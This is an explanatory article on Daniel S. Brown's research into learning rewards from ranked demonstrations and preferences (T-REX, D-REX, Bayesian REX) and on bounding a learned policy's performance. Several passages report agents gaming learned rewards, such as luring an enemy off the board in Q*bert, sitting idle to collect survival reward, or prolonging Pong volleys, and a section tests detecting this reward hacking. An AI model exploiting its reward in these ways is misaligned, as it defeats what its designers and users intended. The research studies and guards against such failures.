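# Daniel S. Brown on learning rewards from demonstrations and verifying value alignment

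## Who Daniel Brown is and what problem he works on

Daniel S. Brown is a computer scientist at the University of Utah who studies how robots and other AI systems can learn what people want from them. His work is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Engineers usually give a learning system a numerical objective, but a system can score highly on a carelessly written objective and still fail at the intended job. Brown's methods infer the objective from human examples and judgements. He and his co-authors, chiefly Scott Niekum and Anca Dragan, developed T-REX, which learns from ranked and imperfect demonstrations; Bayesian REX, which also estimates how uncertain the result is; and value alignment verification, a set of short tests of whether an agent's values match a person's.

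### Career

Brown earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Brigham Young University in 2011, with an honours thesis on portfolio optimisation, and a master's in computer science there in 2013 under Michael Goodrich. Brown writes on his university page that before his doctorate he was a research scientist at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, where he worked on robot swarms, multi-agent planning and search problems that involve risk. He completed his PhD at the University of Texas at Austin in 2020 under Niekum, with a dissertation titled *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, with Dragan and Ken Goldberg. According to his curriculum vitae, he became an assistant professor at Utah in 2022. He leads the Aligned, Robust, and Interactive Autonomy (ARIA) Lab there.

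Brown's early research examined how one person can follow and steer a large group of simple robots. In *Toward Scalable Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, Brown (2013) showed that a simple classifier could identify what a whole swarm was doing from a small sample of its members. In *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, Brown, Kerman and Goodrich proposed that an operator should manage the collective patterns a swarm settles into rather than the individual robots. His Utah lab later returned to swarms, this time using human feedback. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) trained a neural network on people's judgements of which behaviours look alike. They used it to rediscover every known behaviour of one very simple type of swarm and to find two new ones in another.

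Brown taught a course on human-AI alignment at Utah in the autumns of 2022 and 2023. Brown's course page, *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, lists sessions on imitation, learning from preferences, alignment verification, ethics and existential risk. According to Brown's *Course Syllabus* (2023), students read the research in assigned roles, including peer reviewer, archaeologist, hacker and industry practitioner.

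Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with a programme on risks from advanced AI, provided part of the money for this. Its *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment* (2023) records $31,773 for developing the course. Open Philanthropy also recommended $140,000 for Brown's research on ways to verify how far an AI system is aligned with human values. Public agencies pay for more of the lab's work. The National Science Foundation awarded $439,425 for research on guarantees for learned rewards, and Brown's share of a federal project on surgical robots is $765,762.

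### The missing reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out behaviours and comes to repeat those that score well. A reward function R supplies the score. It gives each state s of the world a number, higher for states the person wants more. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which fixes the action it takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Following a policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states the agent passes through, and the return of the trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

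G(τ) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Rewards at every step count equally when γ is 1, and later rewards count for less when it is below 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

All of this assumes that someone has written R down. In *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust AI Systems*, a research statement from before he moved to Utah, Brown invites the reader to try writing R for good driving or for preparing a salad. Driving shows how such attempts can go wrong. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the Stanford roboticist Dorsa Sadigh recalls getting stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The cars were following a rule against touching moving objects, and the rule had no exception for bags.

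In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task instead of writing a reward function. The most direct form is behavioural cloning, in which the engineer trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. This needs no reward function, but the agent doesn't learn what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, so it has little to guide it in states that the demonstrations missed. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, which the agent can then optimise in new situations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, developed the approach in 1998 and refined it with Andrew Ng.

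Behaviour alone never identifies a single reward function. If a reward function gives every state zero, every trajectory has a return of zero and every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. An algorithm that looks only for a reward under which the demonstrator acted optimally can therefore choose this one and learn nothing. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant also leaves its optimal policies unchanged. And quite different goals can require the same actions. Quanta Magazine describes a two-armed robot in Niekum's lab that watches a person put a fork to the left of a plate. At first the robot cannot tell whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table, because both rules put the fork in the same place until somebody moves the plate.

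Researchers deal with this in several ways. Some add a condition that excludes the empty solutions, such as requiring the demonstrations to beat the alternatives by a wide margin. Bayesian IRL, which Brown builds on, keeps many candidate rewards and gives each a probability.

### Linear rewards, feature counts and preferences

Much of Brown's theory uses rewards of the simple form R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of measured features of the state s and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results.

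Take a robot that loads a dishwasher, a task Brown has himself used to describe what he hopes robots will learn. Let the two features record the plates loaded and the plates broken at each step, with weights of 1 and −5. In a careful run the robot loads two plates and breaks none. In a fast run it loads eight and breaks one. The totals, (2, 0) and (8, 1), are the feature counts of the two trajectories. Without discounting, the return equals the weights times the feature counts:

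- careful run: 1 × 2 − 5 × 0 = 2
- fast run: 1 × 8 − 5 × 1 = 3

This form separates what happened from how much the person cares about it. Anyone can get the feature counts from a recording of the run. Only the weights w are unknown, so learning the reward means learning w.

Feature counts also show why ordinary IRL ties a learner's performance to its demonstrator's skill. Pieter Abbeel and Ng's classic 2004 method looks for a policy whose expected feature counts match the demonstrator's. If the counts match, the returns match for every possible w, so the learner does as well as the demonstrator without learning the true weights. But the method doesn't guarantee that the learner will do any better. If a person breaks one plate for every eight loaded, the robot's target is to break plates at the same rate. Methods that assume an optimal demonstrator have a related problem, since they infer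 from the breakage that broken plates hardly matter.

Comparisons offer a way around this, because a person who performs a task badly may still be able to tell which of two attempts went better. To learn from such judgements, a system needs a rule that connects them to returns. *Classical* preference-based methods typically use the Bradley-Terry model, as *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₂ to trajectory τ₁ as

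P(τ₂ preferred to τ₁) = exp(G(τ₂)) / [exp(G(τ₁)) + exp(G(τ₂))]

With returns of 2 for the careful run and 3 for the fast one, the model predicts a 20.1 / (7.4 + 20.1), or about 73%, preference for the fast run. Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 102 and 103 would give the same figure. Equal returns give 50%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Under the model, people sometimes make mistakes, most often when the options are close.

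A learner uses the formula in reverse, starting from the person's choices and searching for weights that make those choices probable. The all-zero reward now does badly because it assigns 50% to every comparison, which gives ten consistent judgements a probability of about one in a thousand. A reward that puts the preferred trajectory ahead by one point each time gives them a probability of 4.4%, about 45 times higher.

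Some ambiguity about the reward remains. Adding the same constant to every state's reward doesn't change which of two equally long trajectories a person prefers. And if loading a plate is worth 1, choosing the fast run shows only that the penalty for breaking a plate is probably less than 6. The model also treats errors as random, so a person who always misjudges one kind of trajectory will mislead the learner, and more comparisons from that person will not help.

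### What Brown argues for

In *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, the abstract of a talk at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Brown (2025) calls ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want "one of the biggest open research challenges in AI alignment and safety". He argues that even experts write poor reward functions, and that demonstrations and preferences are easier to obtain but ambiguous and noisy. A system that learns from them should therefore represent how unsure it is about what the person intends.

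In the earlier research statement, Brown connects this to robustness, the ability of a system to behave acceptably in uncertain or unusual conditions. In his view, the user ultimately determines what counts as robust. He considers human input critical and disagrees with much of the research on robust machine learning, which tries to withstand human input or do without it.

The case for uncertainty is older than Brown's work, and Russell is its best-known advocate. Quanta Magazine, which covers the Austin research through Niekum without naming Brown, explains it with a game from Russell's group. A robot can book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. It estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks first, Harriet turns down the room whenever she would dislike it, so every negative value is replaced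 by 0. If all values in the range are equally likely, asking raises the average from 10 to 18. Russell and his collaborators proved that in general the robot will prefer to let Harriet decide unless it is completely certain what she would do. The argument depends on Harriet knowing what she wants, and Russell himself names two practical obstacles: human behaviour is far from rational, and preferences change.

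Brown groups his research under three aims: maintaining uncertainty about human intent, acting robustly under that uncertainty, and querying people to reduce it. Suppose the demonstrations given to the dishwasher robot leave two candidates for the penalty for breaking a plate: 1, with 80% probability, and 20, with 20% probability. Maintaining uncertainty means keeping both candidates. The difficulty in realistic tasks is the computation, which took days with older Bayesian methods and takes minutes with Bayesian REX.

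A robot that kept only the likelier candidate would choose the fast run, for a return of 7 against 2. The fast run also has the higher average return over both candidates, 3.2 against 2. But if the true penalty for a broken plate is 20, the fast run returns −12. The careful run returns 2 in either case, so a robot designed to guard against the bad outcome will choose it. Brown describes this as hedging, "rather than seeking to uniquely identify the human's reward function". If the penalty is only 1, which the robot rates as likely, the careful run gives up five points of return. Somebody has to decide how much average performance to give up for protection, and Brown takes the mathematics for that trade-off from financial risk management.

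Asking the user a question can make the caution unnecessary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who assigns a broken plate a penalty of 1 would pick the fast run more than 99% of the time, and a person who assigns it a penalty of 20 would almost never pick it, so a single comparison nearly always distinguishes the two. Because every question interrupts someone, Brown and his co-authors have designed algorithms that ask for help only in states that are new to the robot or carry high risk. "We want robots to know when to ask for help," he said at a University of Utah summit in June 2025 (TechBuzz News, 2025).

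More recently he has emphasized guarantees that a user could check. *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, his slides for a 2025 workshop on safe AI, lists three goals: performance bounds for rewards learned from any type of human feedback, policies that stay robust when the reward is uncertain, and "unit tests" for alignment. In programming, a unit test is a small automatic check of one piece of software. In the research statement, he had compared alignment tests to a driving test.

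In public, he mostly discusses harms that already exist or could soon arise. At the Utah summit he spoke about recommender systems that maximise clicks and end up increasing polarisation and misinformation, and about robots that can be misled by small changes to the pixels of a camera image. He appears to have published no views on catastrophic risk, AI timelines or regulation.

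## Learning a reward from ranked, imperfect demonstrations

Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) is an algorithm for learning from people who perform a task badly but can tell the better attempts from the worse ones. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) presented it in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* as a way to overcome the limit that a demonstrator's skill places on ordinary IRL. T-REX looks for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations rank above others, rather than one that makes the demonstrations appear close to optimal. Brown and Wonjoon Goo were joint lead authors, with Prabhat Nagarajan and Niekum as co-authors.

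### How T-REX works

1. A person ranks a set of demonstrations from worst to best. The person gives no scores, and the algorithm needs only the states in each demonstration, not the actions.
2. The program repeatedly picks two demonstrations and cuts a snippet from each. It labels the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one.
3. A neural network assigns a reward to every state. Training adjusts the network until the better snippets tend to have the higher total rewards.
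4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the finished reward function, with no further human feedback.

The third step relies on the Bradley-Terry model, with the network's total reward for each snippet as the return. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ log P(better snippet preferred to worse snippet)

where the sum runs over all pairs of snippets. A pair with equal totals adds 0.69 to the loss. If the better snippet is three points ahead the pair adds only 0.05, and if it is three points behind the pair adds 3.05.

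Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that takes raw screen images as input, but the demonstrations contain thousands of pairs of snippets. Some of the snippet labels are wrong, because the program labels even the weak moments of a strong run as better than the best moments of a weaker run.

### Why a ranking can lead past the best demonstration

Suppose a person loads the dishwasher three times. In the worst run they load two plates and break two, in the middle run they load four and break two, and in the best run they load four and break one. The worst and middle runs differ only in plates loaded, so the weight on loading must be positive. The middle and best runs differ only in breakages, so the weight on breaking must be negative. Any weights that fit the ranking therefore give a higher return to loading ten plates and breaking none, which the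 person never managed.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out a condition that guarantees the learner will beat the average demonstration. It applies to linear rewards whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1:

J(optimal policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here J is the expected return under the true reward, ε is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the optimal policy's and the learner's feature counts for any feature. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the right-hand side. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is far from optimal, since there is more room for improvement. But nobody can check the condition on a real task, because that requires the true reward.

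The same three researchers estimated how fast comparisons rule out wrong reward functions. If each random comparison rules out half of those that remain, seven comparisons remove 99% of them. This figure is idealised, since real comparisons overlap and later ones rule out less. The researchers also concede that drawing truly random comparisons is infeasible.

### Results on games and simulated robots

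Partly trained agents, rather than people, provided the demonstrations in the main Atari experiments. For each of eight games, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true score, saved copies of it at intervals, and recorded 12 full playthroughs by these copies. They ranked the playthroughs by true score. They also blanked out the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network could not use them to predict the ranking.

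When pairing snippets, the researchers required the better one to start no earlier in its game than the worse one did in its own. Without this rule, the opening of a good game could be paired with a late stage of a bad one, in which the player had already cleared more of the screen. They found that the rule improved performance. It also favours rewards that rise as a game goes on, because the preferred snippet tends to come from a later point. This is a useful hint in Breakout, where a player clears a wall of bricks, but it comes from the designers rather than the ranking and could mislead in a task where later states are no better than earlier ones.

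The table shows T-REX scores using the true ranking and using rankings from paid crowd workers. Each T-REX score is the best of three training runs, averaged over 30 games.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of crowd ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
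| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four of them. To check the learned reward, the researchers compared its predictions with the true scores of playthroughs much better than any demonstration. The predictions agreed well with the true scores for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

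They agreed poorly for Q*bert, so the enormous score there is hard to attribute to the learned reward. The agent earned points repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which happens in none of the demonstrations. T-REX scored zero in Hero, where the player must get through a maze, blow up walls and rescue people.

T-REX's results were similarly mixed when it learned from recordings of novice human players. It beat the best human game in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. But it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best human score was 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best was 1,360. Both games, like Hero, involve mazes and competing objectives.

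The team also tested three simulated robots whose goal was to move forward as fast as possible. With its weakest set of demonstrations, the HalfCheetah robot travelled 46.9 units, against 12.5 for the best demonstration. The four-legged Ant did badly, travelling 7.3 units with the better of its two sets of demonstrations, against 54.6 for the best demonstration.

### When the ranking is wrong

People make mistakes when they rank demonstrations. To measure how these mistakes affect T-REX, the researchers repeatedly swapped adjacent demonstrations in the ranking for the Hopper, a one-legged robot. T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. This isn't a general threshold, because they measured it on one robot with one kind of error.

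The crowd rankings were much noisier. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched pairs of games and chose the better one. The researchers collected six answers per pair, used the most common one, and dropped ties and pairs that most workers were unsure about. They describe the resulting labels as 63% to 88% accurate, but their appendix lists 58.6% for Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Label accuracy alone doesn't explain which five, because T-REX beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider with 63% accuracy but not in Pong with almost 80%.

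In a last test, the researchers ordered the robot demonstrations by when the half-trained agent had produced them, so nobody had to rank them. They assumed that a learner improves with practice. This ordering worked slightly better than the true ranking on the weakest HalfCheetah set (51.4 against 46.9) and worse on the weakest Hopper set (10.7 against 15.1).

### Relation to RLHF

T-REX belongs to the same family as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers widely use to train language models. Its central idea appeared earlier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained reward networks with the same preference loss on Atari games and simulated robots. People compared clips one or two seconds long while the agent was still learning, so the labels covered new behavior as it appeared. An Atari game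 took 5,500 human comparisons. T-REX instead applied the loss to a small, fixed set of ranked demonstrations and needed no human labels once policy training began.

This saves a lot of labour but gives up the safeguard of collecting labels during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless volleys. The T-REX reward for Pong had almost the same fault, favouring long games without a clear winner.

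### D-REX: rankings made from noise

Ranking demonstrations is tedious, and many recordings come unranked. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) generates its own runs and ranks them automatically. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator by behavioural cloning. It then runs this policy with increasing amounts of noise, where the agent takes a random action with probability ε instead of the policy's choice. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues used five values of ε from 0.02 to 1 and recorded 20 runs at each. They ranked runs with less noise above runs with more, and passed the ranked runs to T-REX.

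All this assumes that the cloned policy is clearly better than random play and that more noise makes it worse. The researchers support the assumption with a simple model. If the cloned policy picks the best action with probability β in every state, and there are many possible actions, the expected number of mistakes in T steps is

T × [1 − β(1 − ε)]

With β = 0.6 and 100 steps, the policy makes 40 mistakes without noise, 70 when ε is 0.5 and 100 when every action is random. The model assumes mistakes are equally frequent everywhere and doesn't account for how much each one reduces performance, so the researchers also measured how noise affects performance. In the two robot tasks and seven games they tried, performance fell almost steadily as noise rose.

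The learner judges features by how their frequency changes as noise is added. It gives a low reward to features that become more common, gives a high reward to those that disappear, and ignores those that stay the same. If a demonstrator has a pointless habit that random actions disrupt, the learner will mistake the habit for something valuable, and better cloning would not prevent this.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14. HalfCheetah's return rose from 188 to 973 and the Breakout score from 59 to 95. The Q*bert score was again huge, 22,544 against 850, this time because the agent exploited a known loophole in the game. Without Q*bert, the average gain over the best demonstration on Atari was 39%.

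Some of the gain may come from rewarding survival rather than from capturing the demonstrator's intent. To check this, the researchers trained an agent that earned one point for every moment it stayed alive. This agent also beat the best demonstrations in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, and it did better than D-REX in Pong. It failed completely in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive by doing nothing, whereas D-REX learned to play both. However, for each game the researchers had given D-REX four recordings of an idle player, ranked last, because otherwise some agents sat at the start screen collecting small rewards. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the task, and that doing nothing may be the right choice in very risky settings.

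### When a reward rests on the wrong features

Tien, He and colleagues, including Brown and Dragan, raised the main objection to this line of work in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They showed that a reward network can predict preferences almost perfectly and still produce a useless policy. This problem, called causal confusion, occurs when the network bases its reward on something that merely accompanies good behaviour in the training data.

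The team studied three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon and scratches an itch on a person's arm, respectively. The researchers knew the true reward for each task and used it to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories, far more data than T-REX had. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

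| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher return to the bad policy than to the good one, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failure. In Feeding, the bad policy scored 277 under the learned reward and the good policy scored 124. Under the true reward, the bad policy scored −27 and the good policy scored 129.

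In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front in nearly all the training data, so a smaller gap between spoon and mouth goes with success. The network learned to reward a smaller *signed* gap, which becomes more and more negative once the spoon passes the mouth. A policy that maximised this reward moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In Reacher, high speed happened to correlate slightly with high reward, and the trained arm folded up and spun. The training data contained few such states, so testing on similar data could not reveal these faults. Reinforcement learning exposed them because it searches for high rewards even in states that are rare in the training data.

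Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** In Reacher, performance improved almost in step with the number of irrelevant features they removed. In Feeding this did not help, because the misleading feature was one that truly mattered.
- **Errors in the labels.** Simulated raters who made occasional mistakes left test accuracy high while policy performance plunged. In one comparison fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, and adding more data with the same error rate seemed to make matters worse.
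- **Missing information.** When the feeding reward could not take the food into account, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled what was on it.
- **Complicated goals.** No amount of data or network size taught the network what counts as a scratch. Performance rose sharply once the researchers supplied a feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

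The second finding seems to conflict with T-REX's tolerance of 15% errors on the Hopper, probably because the tasks differ. On HalfCheetah, Tien and colleagues learned a roughly correct reward from their two larger datasets. They attribute this to the true reward depending on essentially one feature, forward speed. The running robots on which T-REX did well were therefore an easy case for reward learning.

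Two obvious remedies failed. A penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse because the agent exploited the penalty too. The team also tried a version of Christiano's approach, with 50 rounds of new comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour, and the problem remained. They call that test preliminary, but it suggests that gathering labels during training does not fully solve the problem.

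A successful policy can also be misleading. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) examined standard tests in which an agent learns only from recorded data. On many of them, agents did about as well, or better, when every reward was zero or the same constant. They then picked out the tests where the reward matters. On the two maze tasks among these, choosing comparisons on which several reward networks disagreed worked better than choosing random pairs, as T-REX does.

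Another approach is to make the reward readable. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023), Akansha Kalra and Brown replace the usual neural network with a decision tree, a branching series of tests that a person can in principle follow.

The Utah lab has also applied learning from imperfect demonstrations to medicine. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (2024), by Zohre Karimi, Brown and others, uses it for electrocautery, in which surgeons cut tissue or stop bleeding with an electrically heated instrument.

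### Crowds that want different things

T-REX and standard RLHF fit a single reward function, so they treat disagreement between people as error. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Qian Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned reward ranks trajectories exactly as that group does. In their experiments, the majority contributed ten times as much data as the others, and the network over-rewarded the majority's favoured behaviour. It still learned to avoid unsafe states, which everyone agreed on.

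*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Brown's lab, tries to preserve differences between people's preferences. Its method adapts a reward to each new user, even though the original data doesn't record who gave which answer. Kalra and Brown wrote the paper with Ellen Novoseller and Vernon Lawhern of the US Army Research Laboratory.

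Their method, P3L, turns every trajectory into a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected trajectory from the preferred one in each comparison. Principal component analysis finds the main directions in which these differences vary. One direction might correspond to driving faster, and its opposite to driving more slowly. A new user answers a few questions, and P3L weights each direction by how well it predicts the answers. If a direction gives every answer a probability of 0.9, its opposite gives every answer 0.1 and receives a ninth of the weight. The weighted sum of the directions is the user's reward function, which is used to train a policy with reinforcement learning.

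This works only if people's preferences are roughly combinations of a few shared directions. Kalra and colleagues tested it on simulated driving, reaching, humanoid and kitchen tasks. They report that it predicts new users' choices more accurately than Variational Preference Learning, an earlier method that requires each answer to be labeled with the person who gave it. It also takes much less computation to train, and the resulting policies perform competitively.

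## Measuring uncertainty about the reward and bounding performance

T-REX and D-REX each produce a single reward function, without indicating how many other rewards would explain the same demonstrations equally well. Two years before T-REX, in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Brown and Niekum proposed keeping many candidate rewards and using them to bound how badly a policy might perform.

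### Bounding a policy's loss

A policy's loss is the return of the best possible policy minus its own return, under the same reward. Suppose the dishwasher robot's only options are the careful run and the fast run, and there is an 80% chance that the penalty for a broken plate is 1 and a 20% chance that it is 20. The fast run has no loss if the penalty is 1. If the penalty is 20, its return is −12 and the careful run's is 2, so its loss is 14. The 95th percentile of its loss is therefore 14. The careful run has a loss of 5 if the penalty is 1 and no loss if it is 20, so its 95th percentile is 5. In finance, such a percentile is called value at risk.

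Real tasks have infinitely many candidate weights, so Brown and Niekum draw samples from the posterior using Bayesian IRL. This method assumes that the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(c·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c·Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s, and c sets how much to trust the demonstrator. With c = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and with a very large c the demonstrator almost always chooses the best action. The sampling algorithm, Markov chain Monte Carlo, takes a random walk through the possible weights. It always accepts a step to weights that explain the demonstrations better, and sometimes accepts one to weights that explain them worse. Over a long walk, it visits each region about in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

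The program computes the policy's loss under every sampled reward and sorts the results. Because the number of samples is limited, it takes a value slightly above the plain percentile, such as the 483rd smallest of 500 losses instead of the 475th. The absolute values of the reward weights must sum to 1, because otherwise doubling the weights would double every loss.

Brown and Niekum tested this bound on 200 random grids with eight kinds of terrain, whose penalties the agent had to infer. The bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it was correct in 98% of trials. An older bound by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, which ignores how likely each reward is, was 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine. No policy in these grids can lose more than 10, so the older bound was uninformative. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound's result after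 one.

An experiment in a driving simulator showed why likelihood matters. From one demonstration of collision-free driving, the researchers bounded the loss of three policies: one drove safely but preferred the right lane, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. The new bound ranked them correctly, with values of 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44. A worst-case bound based on feature counts ranked the safe policy worst, because the demonstrator had changed lanes at random and the safe policy's lane use differed most from that.

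The bound's accuracy depends on the choice of c. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, values of c from just above 1 up to 10 gave accurate bounds. With c = 50, the bound often fell below the true loss, because the algorithm treated the demonstrator's mistakes as deliberate choices. Brown and Niekum left the problem of choosing c to later work.

A second difficulty is that each step of the random walk requires new values of Q, which means solving the whole decision problem again. This is feasible on a small grid, but a single solution for an Atari game takes hours.

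### Bayesian REX

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, removed this bottleneck by scoring candidate rewards on preferences instead of actions. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the returns of trajectories that already exist, so nobody has to solve the task in order to judge a candidate. Brown and Niekum (2019) had outlined the method in a workshop paper, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*. It works as follows:

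1. A neural network learns to condense each game screen into 64 numbers, φ(s). It trains on the T-REX ranking loss and on four exercises that need no human labels: identifying the action between two states, predicting the next state, estimating the time between two states, and reconstructing the screen.
2. The program freezes every layer except the last. The reward is now w·φ(s), and only the 64 weights in w remain uncertain.
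3. It adds up the features along each demonstration once and stores the totals, Φ.
4. It scores any candidate w by multiplying the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the human's preferences, with w·Φ as the return of each demonstration.
5. Markov chain Monte Carlo uses these scores to sample weights, rescaling each candidate to length 1.
6. To evaluate a policy, the program runs it 100 times and averages its feature counts. It multiplies them by a matrix that has one sampled w in each row. The product lists the policy's return under every sampled reward, and the 5th percentile of that list is the 0.05-VaR.

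With 12 demonstrations, scoring a candidate reward takes fewer than 800 multiplications. Generating 100,000 samples from 66 preferences took about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor for one sample, or over a century for 100,000. The method gains this speed by restricting the posterior to the last layer, so if the frozen features omit something that matters to the person, every sampled reward omits it too.

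Brown and colleagues compared the average loss of the two methods' policies on grids small enough for both. The poor demonstrations in this test were random walks, which they ranked by true return.

| Method and data | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked poor demonstrations | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
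| Bayesian IRL, poor demonstrations | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal demonstrations ranked above random runs | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 |

Bayesian REX learned as much from ten ranked random walks as Bayesian IRL did from ten optimal demonstrations. But Bayesian IRL did far better with two to five optimal demonstrations, and it also did better when both methods received many optimal ones. The third row is somewhat unfair to Bayesian IRL, because the researchers set its trust parameter to 50, which treats a random walk as nearly perfect behaviour. A variant that learns from both good and bad examples did better, but its lowest loss with 20 demonstrations was 0.843, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

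Bayesian REX also learned to play. Its policies beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested, and they outscored T-REX in three.

### Testing the bound on reward hacking

The researchers' larger claim is that the 0.05-VaR can reveal reward hacking. They tested this by evaluating four checkpoints of an agent trained on the true score, along with a policy that never acts. In several games an idle player survives for a very long time, so a reward that is slightly positive at each step adds up to a large return. The table shows results for three games.

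| Game | Policy | Predicted mean return | 0.05-VaR | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Weakest saved agent | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| | Strongest saved agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| | Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Weakest saved agent | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| | Strongest saved agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| | Trained on the likeliest learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
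| | Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Weakest saved agent | 24.3 | 10.8 | 339 |
| | Strongest saved agent | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| | Do nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider the bound works as intended. The idle policy has the highest predicted mean but by far the worst bound. It runs for about 100,000 steps, compared with 3,000 for the strongest saved agent, so tiny differences in the value that sampled rewards assign to an idle step add up to a very large spread in total reward.

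This only helps if some of the sampled rewards penalise idling. In Seaquest too few did, and the idle policy's bound was over 30 times higher than that of any real player. In Breakout the idle policy's bound was below those of the three better agents but still above that of the weakest, even though the weakest agent scored points. Enduro and Space Invaders were easier because the idle policy had the lowest mean as well as the lowest bound. Beam Rider is thus the only one of the five games where the bound fully corrected a mistake in the mean.

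Breakout also shows the opposite error. The best policy, with a score of 401, has the worst bound in the table for that game, so anyone choosing a policy by its bound would have rejected it. No demonstration scored above 32, so the rankings contained no evidence about the upper rows of bricks, and some sampled rewards penalized hitting them.

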